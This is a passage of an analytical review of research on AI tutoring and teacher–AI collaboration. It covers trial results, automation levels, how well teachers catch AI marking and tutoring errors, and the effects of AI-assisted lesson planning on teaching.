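The SCALE Initiative's brief *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* rates the effectiveness of AI-only tutoring as "unknown", which does not mean ineffective. It also defines high-impact tutoring as live teaching led by a human, so no AI-only program could qualify, however much its students learned. The brief's preference for tools that help human tutors has better support. It explains that the strongest results so far come from such tools, including Tutor CoPilot.

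According to the same summary, human oversight improves engagement with AI tutors but not achievement. The evidence for that second claim is thin. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials in which all students had the same AI reading tutor and only some had a human helper. The helpers checked in with small groups, encouraged them, and dealt with technical problems, but did not teach reading.

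| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 174, grades 1 to 5 | 181, grades 1 to 3 |
| Setting | After-school program | During school |
| Helpers | Program staff | Middle-school students who read well |
| Share who ever used the tutor, without a helper | 61% | 53% |
| Weekly use without a helper | 2.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Extra weekly use with a helper | About 1 minute | 4.4 minutes |

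Students with helpers read 71% more stories in one district and 80% more in the other, but their reading scores did not improve. This is unsurprising, since the provider recommended at least 30 minutes of use a week, and a helper added only about 22 minutes over the whole trial in District A and 98 minutes in District B. Robinson said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out."

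Among students without a helper, those who used the tutor tended to be stronger readers and were less likely to receive special education. Together with the results from Sierra Leone, this suggests that AI tutors may widen gaps between students unless someone gets weaker students to use them.

More support can have a larger effect. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, India, that all had access to Khan Academy, and attributed very large gains to supervised support for using the software in school. Matthew Kraft, an economist at Brown University, agrees that organisation matters but doubts that students always need a close relationship with a tutor. He told Education Week (2026) that more structured adaptive software has shown promising results when schools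 implement it well.

These trials isolate the effect of human support and don't test teacher control. The helpers in Robinson's trials made no decisions about reading instruction, so the software had the same control with or without them. Alpha's guides are in much the same position. If students need an adult to get them working, a school could hire guides to do that and leave every academic decision to software. Supporters of teacher control need evidence that students learn more when the adult can also change the lesson.

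### Too many differences at once

It is tempting to line up these trials by level and see where students learned most.

| Trial | Students and subject | Time with the software | Compared with | Nearest level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Grades 7 and 8, maths | About 15 hours in two months | Ordinary lessons | 2 | +0.26 SD |
| Tennessee | Grades 6 to 8, remedial maths | About 30 minutes a week | Ordinary remedial sessions | 3 | +0.06 SD per year |
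| Maryland | Undergraduates, many subjects | None for about 85% of students | Same courses without the assistant | 2 | −0.37 SD |
| Ennion and McLellan | Ages 16 to 18, maths | Two sets of questions | Human tutor or internet search | 4 | Human tutor felt easier |
| Robinson and colleagues | Grades 1 to 5, reading | About 3 to 10 minutes a week with a helper | Same software without a helper | 4 | No gain in reading |

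Level 2 has both the best result and the worst, so the level can't explain the results by itself. The software, subject, students' age and hours of use also differ from row to row, and any of them could matter more than who made the decisions. For example, a Sierra Leonean class that spent 15 hours with Gemini probably had more AI tutoring than most of the Maryland undergraduates in one course section combined.

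The comparison groups differ as well. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, and Oreopoulos and Low note that adaptive software tends to have larger effects where it replaces especially weak teaching. In Tennessee, 14 of the 18 schools already used other maths software in at least some of their ordinary remedial sessions, so the trial compared Khan Academy with a mixture of automation levels, from a teacher with worksheets to programs that also chose each student's problems. The difference between 0.26 and 0.06 therefore doesn't measure the value of a teacher-led lesson.

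### A trial that varies only the level

To find out whether control matters, researchers have to keep the software the same and change who makes the decisions. The Lumilo experiment did part of this by changing what teachers could see. Three others changed what the software did:

- Chung and colleagues gave Taiwanese students in an optional programming course the same AI tutor. As The Hechinger Report explains, some had problems chosen for them by software, while others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. The first group scored 0.15 SD higher on a handwritten exam without AI, according to AEI, and beginners gained most.
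- Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, randomly varied whether more than 6,000 Tennessee students had AI help and whether they had to master a skill before moving on. Students with AI help attempted fewer questions but answered more of those accurately. Oreopoulos and Low describe the effect on a test a week later as small and uncertain.
- Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students a textbook alone, an AI tutor they could use only after reading, or an AI tutor with no restriction.

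The Taiwanese result is the best evidence here for automating the choice of problems. But the study compared software with a fixed list, and deciding between levels 1 and 2 requires comparing software with a teacher. The students had also volunteered for the course, and many were highly motivated.

A trial of the automation levels themselves could compare three versions of one fractions program that contain the same problems and make the same estimates of what each student knows.

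| Decision | Level 1 version | Level 2 version | Level 3 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and goal | Teacher | Teacher | Teacher |
| Next problem | Software suggests, teacher decides | Software | Software |
| Feedback on steps | Teacher | Teacher | Software |
| When to move on | Teacher | Teacher | Software, with alerts about students who are stuck |

The first two versions would calculate the same next problem for each student. At level 1, the teacher would receive it as a suggestion and could accept it for the whole class, change it for a group, or ignore it. At level 2, it would go straight to the student. Any difference in learning between these versions would come from who decided and from the time the teacher spent deciding. Level 3 changes both feedback and pace, so a school would learn whether the combination works better but not which change was responsible. A fourth version with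 automatic feedback and teacher-set pace could separate the two effects.

Researchers should randomly assign the versions to whole classes or grades within each school and give all teachers the same amount of training. They should schedule the same amount of lesson time for everyone but let actual use vary, because a teacher's involvement may help students partly by getting them to practise. Students should take the final test on paper some weeks later, and researchers should report results separately for those who started behind.

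A trial comparing levels of automation would have to be large. The confidence interval from the Sierra Leone trial implies a standard error (the typical error in the estimate) of about 0.12 SD. As a rule, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error, here about 0.33 SD. Differences between neighbouring levels are probably smaller than that. The Tennessee trial, with 53 grade groups and two years of data, had a standard error of about 0.035 SD for a school year and could detect an effect of about 0.10 SD. A trial of that size could usefully compare two levels, and adding a third would take roughly 50% more groups.

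The software should also record every suggestion that teachers changed. If teachers at level 1 accepted nearly all the software's suggestions, their students would have had almost the same lessons as students at level 2, and equal test scores would show only that the teachers had rarely used their control.

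## Whether a supervising teacher can catch the software's mistakes

Accepting nearly all the software's suggestions does no harm while they are good, but levels 2 and 3 depend on the teacher noticing the bad ones. Laws such as the EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of some educational software. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) quotes a researcher from one of the largest experiments on the subject, who said that whether such oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested". In the experiments that test it, people miss a good share of the errors.

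### Why monitoring is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable at it, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But even a motivated person can't watch closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. Bainbridge also pointed out that if designers give a decision to a computer because it can weigh more information faster, a person can't check that decision at the same speed and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

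When adaptive practice software gives a student a problem about common denominators, the problem may look reasonable to the teacher. But the teacher could confirm that it was the right one only by redoing the software's estimate of what the student knows.

People who hand over a task also lose track of it. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with an automated adviser that later failed. Those who had left the decisions to the adviser understood the situation less well and took longer to decide once they were on their own. A teacher at level 3 has the same difficulty when an alert arrives 20 minutes into a lesson. By then the student has done a dozen problems that the teacher neither chose nor saw, and the teacher has to work out what happened before helping.

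*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a teacher lets an undeserved low mark stand. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine gave no warning, as when a teacher overlooks a student who is stuck but appears in green on the dashboard. In a flight simulation by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), people with a usually reliable warning aid missed more events when it failed than people who had no aid.

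A classroom, unlike a cockpit, has students who can alert the teacher when something is wrong, although students in the Tennessee trial seldom asked Khanmigo for help.

### What one teacher has time to check

The strictest form of supervision is for the teacher to approve everything before a student sees it. Suppose 28 students are chatting with an AI tutor and each sends it one message every two minutes. The tutor drafts 14 replies a minute, so a teacher who approves each one has about four seconds for it (60 ÷ 14 = 4.3). That is enough to read perhaps 18 words, but not to look at the student's earlier messages, and it leaves no time for anything else in the classroom.

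The alternative is to let the software run and have it alert the teacher. Suppose 4 of the 28 students are stuck, and the software flags 80% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the other 24. On average it flags 3.2 students who are stuck and 2.4 who are not, so 57% of its 5.6 alerts are right. This is manageable, because if each visit takes 24 seconds, as in the Lumilo pilots, the teacher can see every flagged student in a little over two minutes.

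The designers can make the alert stricter or looser, but each setting has a cost:

| Setting | Stuck students it catches | Others it wrongly flags | Alerts | Share that are right | Stuck students missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 3% | 3.1 | 77% | 1.6 |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 5.6 | 57% | 0.8 |
| Loose | 95% | 25% | 9.8 | 39% | 0.2 |

With the strict setting, a teacher who visits only flagged students will miss one or two who need help. With the loose setting, most alerts are false, and the teacher may stop responding to them. The share of correct alerts also depends on how many students are stuck in a given lesson. If only one is stuck, the middle setting produces 3.5 alerts and 23% are right, although the software is no worse than before. A teacher who reads that an alert is "80% accurate" therefore still knows very little about how often to believe it.

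### Tutors who approved every message

Google and the maths platform Eedi tried the stricter kind of supervision in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025, using LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini trained for teaching. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes the trial, which involved 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, and 165 students aged 13 to 15.

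Students worked through short units of multiple-choice questions. When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform gave them either a pre-written hint about the misconception behind their answer (91 students) or a chat (74 students). For each chat, the platform randomly chose between a human tutor alone and LearnLM with a human supervisor. The supervisor had to approve each message LearnLM drafted, editing or replacing it until they would be satisfied to send it themselves.

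LearnLM wrote 3,617 drafts. Tutors approved 74.4% of them unchanged, or 76.4% counting those in which they altered only a character or two, usually to remove an emoji. The results, adjusted for students' earlier performance, were as follows:

| Share of students who then answered correctly | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
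| At least one later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Supervised LearnLM did at least as well as human tutors on all three measures. The most interesting result is its lead of 5.5 percentage points on the last measure, a single question on a new topic, asked the same day. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so LearnLM was probably better but may not have been. One same-day question is also weak evidence of lasting learning.

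Experienced teachers were willing to send about three-quarters of the drafts as their own words. The approval rate is much weaker evidence of whether they would have caught a mistake, because a tutor who reads every draft carefully and one who clicks "approve" without reading can leave the same record. After the trial, tutors reviewed the drafts and found nothing harmful and only five factual errors, which the researchers report as 0.1% of the total. But by the researchers' description, this review covered the 926 drafts that tutors had changed, so it would have missed any mistake in the 2,691 they had approved.

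The trial also had no group that used LearnLM without a supervisor, so it can't show how much the tutors' edits helped. The edits suggest that supervision was useful, though mostly not for catching wrong maths. Pacing was the most common reason for an edit (44%). LearnLM tended to keep prompting students to explain answers they had already got right, and tutors let the students move on before they lost patience. Another 34% of edits made a message clearer or more accurate, and 20% changed its tone. One tutor wanted to greet a student she had already helped twice, but LearnLM had no record of the earlier chats.

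Having a tutor approve every message is expensive. In a later simulation, tutors could handle 3.5 chats at once with LearnLM's drafts, compared with 2.3 on their own. A typical supervised chat had about eight drafts and lasted about five minutes, so a tutor at full capacity reviewed a draft roughly every 11 seconds. Even at that rate, a class of 28 students all chatting at once would need eight tutors. The researchers estimate that LearnLM reduced the cost of a session only from £1.00 to £0.86, because the AI costs less than half a penny and nearly all the rest is the tutor's time. A school that requires approval of every message therefore gives up most of the savings that make AI tutoring attractive.

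### Teachers who check AI marks

Researchers have to plant mistakes to find out how many of them supervisors catch. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment that did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's answer marked 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of its five parts were correct. The mark was always wrong, because either four parts were correct and the answer deserved 8, or only one was correct and it deserved 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system, then asked the teacher for their own mark.

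| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Teachers' average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | The same, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from AI ended up 0.3 points (22%) further from the fair mark than other teachers, after adjustment for teachers' characteristics. When the mark was too lenient, believing it came from AI made no significant difference. Automation bias among these teachers therefore disadvantaged students who deserved better marks.

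However, the label mattered less than the study's title suggests. The suggested mark was three points off, and even teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, although they only had to count the correct parts. Some may have thought certain parts deserved more weight. The experiment had no group that marked without a suggestion, so it can't show how much the suggested 5 influenced the teachers. Two other registered experiments, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* and *Teacher Biases and AI*, include marking without AI. The second also gives some teachers a deliberately harsh assistant.

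Goulas and colleagues think teachers left harsh AI marks alone when they saw the system as competent and responsible. But they asked teachers how they saw the system only after the teachers had given their own marks, so some answers may have been justifications for those marks. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but a school probably shouldn't assume that its keenest AI users will be the best at catching the software's mistakes.

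Real AI marks are sometimes too low and sometimes too high. According to the University of Cambridge, researchers who compared AI and human marks for university essays found that AI marks cluster towards the middle. On average, every AI system gave several points less to an essay that a human marked 75 out of 100, a solid first. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* reports that two versions of ChatGPT mostly gave 50 bioscience essays higher marks than humans did, and that one essay got a mark that differed by 40 points out of 100. If the Greek result applies to essays, teachers would be most likely to defer to AI on the strongest essays in the Cambridge study.

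### When advice misleads and when people ignore it

Checking can also fail because people reject good advice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people with no tutoring background to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. They counted praise as effective if it named what the student did and credited effort instead of just saying "good job". An AI gave its own verdict, which the researchers set to be right 80% of the time.

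| | Trained tutors | Others |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct judgements overall** | | |
| No AI | 70% | 71% |
| AI verdict | 70% | 74% |
| **Wrong judgements when the AI was wrong** | | |
| No AI | 52% | 54% |
| AI verdict | 66% | 76% |
| AI verdict with written explanation | 75% | 80% |
| **Wrong judgements when the AI was right** | | |
| No AI | 25% | 22% |
| AI verdict | 21% | 13% |
| AI verdict with written explanation | 16% | 12% |

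Both groups did worse than the AI would have done alone. The tutors resisted wrong advice somewhat better than the others, but they also rejected more correct advice, and so gained almost nothing from the AI's verdict. Their average age was 22, so teachers with decades of experience might do better.

The rows without AI suggest a more basic limit on supervision. Tutors working alone were wrong about half the time on the cases that the AI got wrong, compared with a quarter of the time on the other cases. The tutors and the AI tended to make mistakes on the same cases, so this kind of check lacked the different strengths that hybrid arrangements depend on.

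A written explanation made people more likely to accept the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't significantly improve their accuracy. Tutors also took longer, spending about ten seconds on a case with an explanation and six on one with only the verdict. Ten seconds is more than twice the time a teacher could give each chat message in a class of 28.

Small changes to the task may help more. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) found that people checking AI output corrected fewer errors when they had to type in the right value. Bonus pay made no meaningful difference, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been told about possible errors reported noticing some, compared with 82% of the rest. Neither study was about teachers, and people who notice some errors may still miss most of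 them. Still, the studies suggest that an override should take one click, and that a product's marketing could make its users worse at checking it.

Teachers say they check the software's work. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), a pilot in schools around Puget Sound in Washington State, the volunteer teachers didn't treat AI marks as final and valued the written comments more than the scores. Teachers who tried the dashboard in *LearnLens* (2025) trusted its AI summaries of what students had written but doubted its suggestions for changing lessons. They were right to be careful with the suggestions, but a wrong summary may be harder to catch. Teachers can judge a suggestion by what they know about teaching, but to check a summary they have to read the students' answers, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

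### When teachers override mastery decisions

The most closely studied override in tutoring systems is when a teacher moves a student to a new topic before the software marks the current one as mastered. In *How Mastery Learning Works at Scale*, Ritter, Yudelson and colleagues (2016) examined these early moves in Cognitive Tutor over a school year and linked them to poorer performance, especially among struggling students.

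Israni, Pane and Sales (2018), in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, give a more detailed picture. They analysed the program's records for 4,460 students at 18 high schools that used it in a large two-year trial. The curriculum consists of short sections, each of which could end in one of four ways:

| How the section ended | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The student mastered its skills | 84.7% | 80.8% |
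| The student ran out of problems, and the software moved them on | 13.1% | 14.7% |
| The teacher moved the student | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| The student stopped using the program there | 1.3% | 2.4% |

Teachers rarely overrode the software. The software itself moved students on without mastery far more often than teachers did, about 16 times as often in the first year. A teacher supervising the program properly would have wanted to know about those students, since each had used up a section's problems without learning its skills.

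Teachers seem to have had several reasons for overriding. In about 40% of cases, at least three-quarters of the class had already left the section, so the teacher was probably helping a slow student catch up. Some teachers in Texas moved most of a class on the same day. In Michigan, some moved nearly everyone out of particular sections, perhaps because they considered those sections unnecessary. Overrides were also more common in the second half of the year, as state tests approached.

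Few of these overrides seem to be judgements about a particular student. Differences between schools accounted for 30% to 43% of the variation in overrides, and differences between states for another fifth. Differences between students accounted for 3% or less. School timetables or state tests may explain much of the teachers' decisions.

Students whose teacher moved them at least once scored about 0.15 SD lower on the final algebra test than similar classmates. Teachers didn't choose at random which students to move, so part of this gap may exist because they moved students who were already struggling in ways that earlier tests didn't capture. If an unmeasured difference of this kind mattered as much as students' earlier scores, the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to a loss of 0.29 SD.

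The estimated effects also varied widely between classrooms, with a standard deviation of 0.18. If they follow a normal distribution, moving students on helped in roughly one classroom in five. Israni and colleagues did not estimate separate effects for each reason. Skipping a section that a student already understands plausibly does less harm than skipping one that later work depends on, but their results can't confirm this.

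The program as a whole had its clearest benefit, about 0.2 SD, in the second year, when teachers overrode it and schools rearranged its topics more than in the first. This suggests that students could benefit without strictly following the software's sequence. It doesn't show that the overrides helped, because teachers also had another year of experience with the program.

### What teachers can see of students' chats with AI

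A teacher can override a mastery decision because the program shows each student's progress. Teachers usually can't see students' chats with a general AI tool, and the SCALE Initiative says schools should evaluate the depth of unmonitored interaction, among other things, before they let students use AI directly.

One reason teachers want to see these chats is that they and their students want different things from AI. *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 educators and 90 students. Educators generally preferred hints that leave the reasoning to the student and rated requests for finished code as the least useful for learning. Students were more likely to want direct help. Educators also asked for limits that fit the course and a way to oversee how students use the tool.

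An instructor can't realistically read every chat. The introductory programming class whose data Ma et al. used for their dashboard had 22 students and 230 chats, which would take more than 11 hours to read at three minutes each. The dashboard has a second AI read each chat after it ends and write a short report, which the instructor sees instead of the chat. The report counts the kinds of question the student asked, such as requests for help with planning or debugging, summarises how the chat went, and lists possible risks, such as asking for direct answers.

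Six university instructors explored the dashboard for about half an hour. They all agreed that the summaries were trustworthy, but they couldn't compare them with what the students and the AI had written, so their ratings can't show that the summaries were accurate. Ma et al. acknowledge that the reports may be incomplete or wrong. If the second AI misses a bad explanation by the first, the instructor can't discover it from the dashboard. One instructor therefore asked to see the details for students at risk, and another suggested letting students choose how much to share.

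The eight students in the study were comfortable with instructors seeing summaries of what they found difficult, but some did not want instructors to see their exact words, their half-formed ideas or even how many questions they had asked. One warned that using the reports to detect plagiarism would set students against teachers and make students less willing to use the tool. If instructors demand full transcripts, students could therefore take their questions to a chatbot that the university doesn't monitor, and instructors would see less.

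## Whether handing over preparation and marking weakens teaching

Teachers need to know their subject and their students well to notice when software is wrong. They build much of that knowledge by planning lessons and marking, and many now give part of this work to generative AI. In the OECD's 2024 survey, 57% of lower secondary teachers agreed that AI helps to write or improve lesson plans.

Some people expect handing over preparation and marking to help students because it gives teachers more time for them. According to *Relief or displacement?* (2025), teachers say they put the hours they save into individual feedback, lessons adapted to different students, and other support. Others expect teachers to lose knowledge and skills they gain from doing this work. A teacher who writes 15 fractions problems has to think about which mistakes each one would reveal, and finds out who made them by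 marking 28 sets of answers. A teacher named Kane told Education Week (2025) that only years of experience make it possible to judge what AI produces, and that relying on it heavily might "stunt my growth as a teacher". The OECD warns that extensive use of AI for marking, feedback or planning could erode teachers' skills.

Both predictions could be right. A teacher who hands over preparation and marking might have more time for students this year but be worse at explaining fractions in five years.

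### When teachers got an AI assistant

*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, June 2026) reports one of the first randomised trials to measure how teachers' use of AI affects their students. The trial ran for ten weeks in spring 2025 at 14 schools in a private Turkish chain, with 193 teachers and 2,816 middle and high school students. The researchers randomly chose some teachers to receive an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and adapted to the national curriculum, while the others taught as usual. Some teachers with the assistant also got weekly reminders showing how much they had used it.

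The assistant could help with planning, assessment, feedback and adapting work to different students. But the educational psychologist Paul Kirschner reports in *Efficient ≠ Good* that about two-thirds of teachers' conversations with it were requests for materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams. The median conversation contained two prompts, so teachers typically asked for something and followed up at most once.

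Students whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation was 0.11 SD lower, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 46th percentile. Average exam results did not change significantly, but among students of lower-performing teachers, exam results fell by 0.129 SD and confidence by 0.183 SD. Students of stronger teachers showed no reliable loss and may have gained slightly.

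Teachers were classed as "lower-performing" if their students had lower marks before the experiment, which could partly reflect the students rather than the teaching. An outside body ran the exams, so stricter marking by these teachers can't explain the fall. But scores were already very high, and an exam on which many students get nearly full marks can hide both gains and losses among the best students.

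These teachers formally kept full control, so even a school that banned everything above level 1 would have allowed the assistant. But a teacher who can change any part of a worksheet may still hand it out unchanged.

Sungu told Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, that teachers who use AI-generated material may lose their personal voice, making lessons more uniform and a little more boring. Stronger teachers may also treat the AI's output as a first draft, while weaker ones use it as it is. Pedro (2026), in *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?*, finds another explanation more relevant: some teachers thought less deeply about their lessons. The researchers did not observe any lessons or examine the materials, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

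The comparison group could also use other AI tools, so the trial measured the effect of giving teachers this particular assistant, not the difference between teaching with and without AI. Sungu suggests in FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* that the results may understate the risk. They would if the other tools did similar harm.

Motivation dropped more when teachers had already used AI heavily before the trial. These teachers also became more pessimistic about whether AI helps students learn, while those who had used it less became more optimistic. Sungu and colleagues suggest that people are impressed at first by a tool that answers any request instantly and notice its drawbacks later. They also describe a principal-agent problem, in which one person acts for another but has different interests. For example, a teacher who accepts a generic worksheet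 saves an evening's work but gives students a duller lesson.

This is good evidence that an AI assistant can make some teaching worse while teachers are using it. To find out whether the teachers became less skilled, researchers would have had to take the assistant away and see how well the teachers could plan without it.

### Faster planning in English schools

An English trial gives the best evidence that AI saves teachers time. In *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 68 schools, with 259 science teachers of students aged 11 to 13, to use ChatGPT for planning or to avoid generative AI, so the comparison was cleaner than in Turkey. Teachers recorded their planning time in a weekly online diary, and the researchers compared the two groups over the last five of the ten weeks, after teachers had had time to learn the tool.

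Teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons, compared with 81.5 minutes for the other teachers. The ChatGPT group saved 25.3 minutes, or 31%, although they used ChatGPT for only about a third of the lessons. The Education Endowment Foundation, which co-funded the trial, gives this result a high security rating on its *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* page, meaning that it considers the result reliable.

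The evidence on quality is weaker. Five science teachers ranked 30 sets of lesson materials, 15 from each group, without knowing which teachers had used ChatGPT. They looked for clear materials, activities that engaged students and checked their understanding, a suitable level for the class, and accurate science (Miller, *History with HAL 9000*). They found no difference between the groups. But with only 15 sets per group, a difference would have to be about one SD (2.8 × √(2/15) ≈ 1.0), which is very large, for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Teachers also chose which materials to send in, and Poet and Aston think they probably sent the ones they were happiest with (*Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time*).

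The panel judged the materials after teachers had checked and adapted them. Miller therefore concludes that AI, moderated by a teacher, helped to produce lessons that seemed just as good, but that this doesn't show that AI's own lessons are as good as a teacher's. The panel also had to judge the materials without imagining how a teacher would deliver them. A worksheet could rank well and still lead to a dull lesson, so the English result doesn't contradict the Turkish one.

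The teachers mostly used the time they saved for other planning or teaching tasks, or to work less. If a teacher spent all 25.3 minutes saved each week on one class of 28, each student would get about 54 seconds more attention. That is a small gain, but teachers might save more if they used ChatGPT for all their classes. Working less is also a benefit in a profession that struggles to keep its staff.

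Miller worries that teachers who haven't written a quiz themselves may be less ready to respond to students' answers. But the same could happen with any ready-made material, and seven of the nine schools studied more closely already planned lessons centrally. In such schools, ChatGPT may replace a colleague's slides rather than the teacher's own thinking. Kirschner would count using either ChatGPT's material or a colleague's as a loss, because teachers choose examples and anticipate misconceptions while preparing.

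Almost all the teachers in the English study were science specialists, with nine years' experience on average. Those who felt less sure of the subject saved more time, but Poet and Aston note that they may also find the output harder to check. The Turkish results are most worrying for these teachers, because they have the most to learn from planning and are the least able to spot a bad explanation.

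### Marking and writing hints

AI can save time on marking too. *Towards Synergistic Teacher-AI Interactions with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Cukurova, Suraworachet and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Liu and others in which marking with AI took 44% less time than marking by hand and was 6% more accurate. If a teacher normally spends two minutes on each of 28 tests, a 44% saving would cut the total from 56 minutes to about 31.

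What a teacher learns from marking depends on what the software does. Sil, Chaudhuri and Raman (2024), in *Can AI assistance aid in the grading of handwritten answer sheets?*, tested software that only highlighted important keywords in scanned answers. Graders took 31% less time per answer, though they still decided each mark. A teacher who works this way still looks at every student's answer, though perhaps only at the highlighted parts. A teacher who only approves a finished mark may not look at the answer at all, and automation bias makes that more likely.

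Sometimes the software's comments aren't good enough to pass on. In the Puget Sound pilot of AI grading, *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* reports that 42% of teachers did not find the feedback useful. It was vague or unhelpful for 24% and incorrect or misleading for 18%. Other teachers used it as a first draft that helped them identify misconceptions, which suggests that AI marking can also help teachers understand their class.

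Cukurova and colleagues also cite *PromptHive* (Reza, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a study of feedback that people and AI wrote together. Ten maths experts wrote instructions that a language model used to generate hints for a whole college algebra textbook. This took a few hours instead of several months and more than halved the experts' mental workload. In a test with 358 college students, the hints worked about as well as hints experts had written by hand.

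But the experts were writing for a tutoring system rather than for their own students, and they had all written hints by hand before. The study therefore supports letting people who can already write hints hand that work to a model. It does not show whether someone could learn to write hints by writing instructions for a model.

### What teachers hand over and what they keep

Using AI often creates new work for teachers. *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools* (Mishra, 2025) discusses interviews by Neil Selwyn, Marita Ljungqvist and Anders Sonesson with 57 secondary teachers in Sweden and Australia. All had experience with generative AI and felt confident using it, yet they spent much of their effort checking, adjusting, rejecting and rewriting what it produced. This work uses a teacher's judgement and might sharpen it, but a new teacher may not yet have enough judgement to see what needs fixing.

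In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) asked 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, which tasks they would hand over to AI. Nine accepted drafts or substantial help with lesson plans, but none would let AI draft the learning objectives. Eleven did not use it to encourage students or support them emotionally. Those who would accept AI marking wanted the model to have a rubric or marking criteria.

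Farooq and colleagues conclude that teachers delegate part of a task when an outside standard, such as a textbook or rubric, defines a correct result and they can check the output against it. This would also be a sensible rule for protecting teachers' skill, because a teacher who cannot apply the standard should not delegate the check. But the rule didn't explain every choice. Several government-school teachers refused to let AI mark quizzes that had answer keys because they expected students to look for signs of the teacher's effort.

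These teachers described what they did or would do, and nobody observed them at work. Checking takes time, and private schools supported this better than government schools, where one of the teachers had classes of 50 to 70. A teacher may intend to check every lesson plan but be unable to keep doing so a few weeks into term.

### Replacement, complementarity and augmentation

Molenaar's scale can't easily distinguish a teacher who rewrites an AI lesson plan from one who just prints it, because both teachers still make the decision. Mutlu Cukurova, professor of learning and artificial intelligence at University College London, criticises the scale for focusing on who does which task. This focus is useful for measuring productivity, but it leaves out what teachers learn from doing the work.

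Cukurova (2024), in *The Interplay of Learning, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence in Education*, distinguishes three ways to use AI, which differ in how much the AI does and how much the teacher controls. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman treats these as separate questions. SingTeach's *Moving Beyond the Hype of AI in Education* (2024) places most traditional educational technology low on both automation and teacher control.

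| | Low teacher control | High teacher control |
|---|---|---|
| **Low automation** | Most traditional educational technology | *Complementarity*: AI supplies information or support, and the teacher acts |
| **High automation** | *Replacement*: AI does the task with little or no oversight | *Augmentation*: teacher and AI work closely together, and the teacher becomes more competent |

"Complementarity" is narrower here than in Holstein and Aleven's work, where it covers any division of labour that uses the different strengths of teachers and software. Augmentation is the important addition because it implies that more automation does not necessarily reduce the teacher's control.

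In slides for a talk, *A Conceptual Framework for Teacher-AI Teaming in Education*, Cukurova classifies most teachers' current use of generative AI as replacement and says it can improve performance while "leaving teacher competence flat or declining". Cukurova cites the English planning trial as evidence that performance can improve without learning, but that trial measured only time and materials, so it doesn't show whether the teachers' competence changed. The Turkish trial fits Cukurova's description better, because teachers with full formal control seem to have used the assistant mainly as a replacement.

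### One test marked in five ways

Cukurova and colleagues divide the ways teachers and AI work together into five levels of *teaming*. Suppose a class takes a fractions test, and one student answers a two-mark question, 3/4 + 1/6, by writing 9/12 + 2/12 = 11/24. The student has found a common denominator but then added the denominators.

- **Transactional:** The teacher uploads all 28 tests and asks for marks and comments. The software gives this answer no marks and adds a reminder about denominators. The teacher looks it over and hands it back.
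- **Situational:** The software also reports that six students made this mistake. The teacher remembers that four of them missed Tuesday's lesson, and goes over it with them again.
- **Operational:** Before the software marks anything, the teacher tells it to give one mark for the conversion and one for the addition, and to write each comment as a question. The student gets one mark and the question "How many twelfths do you have altogether?"
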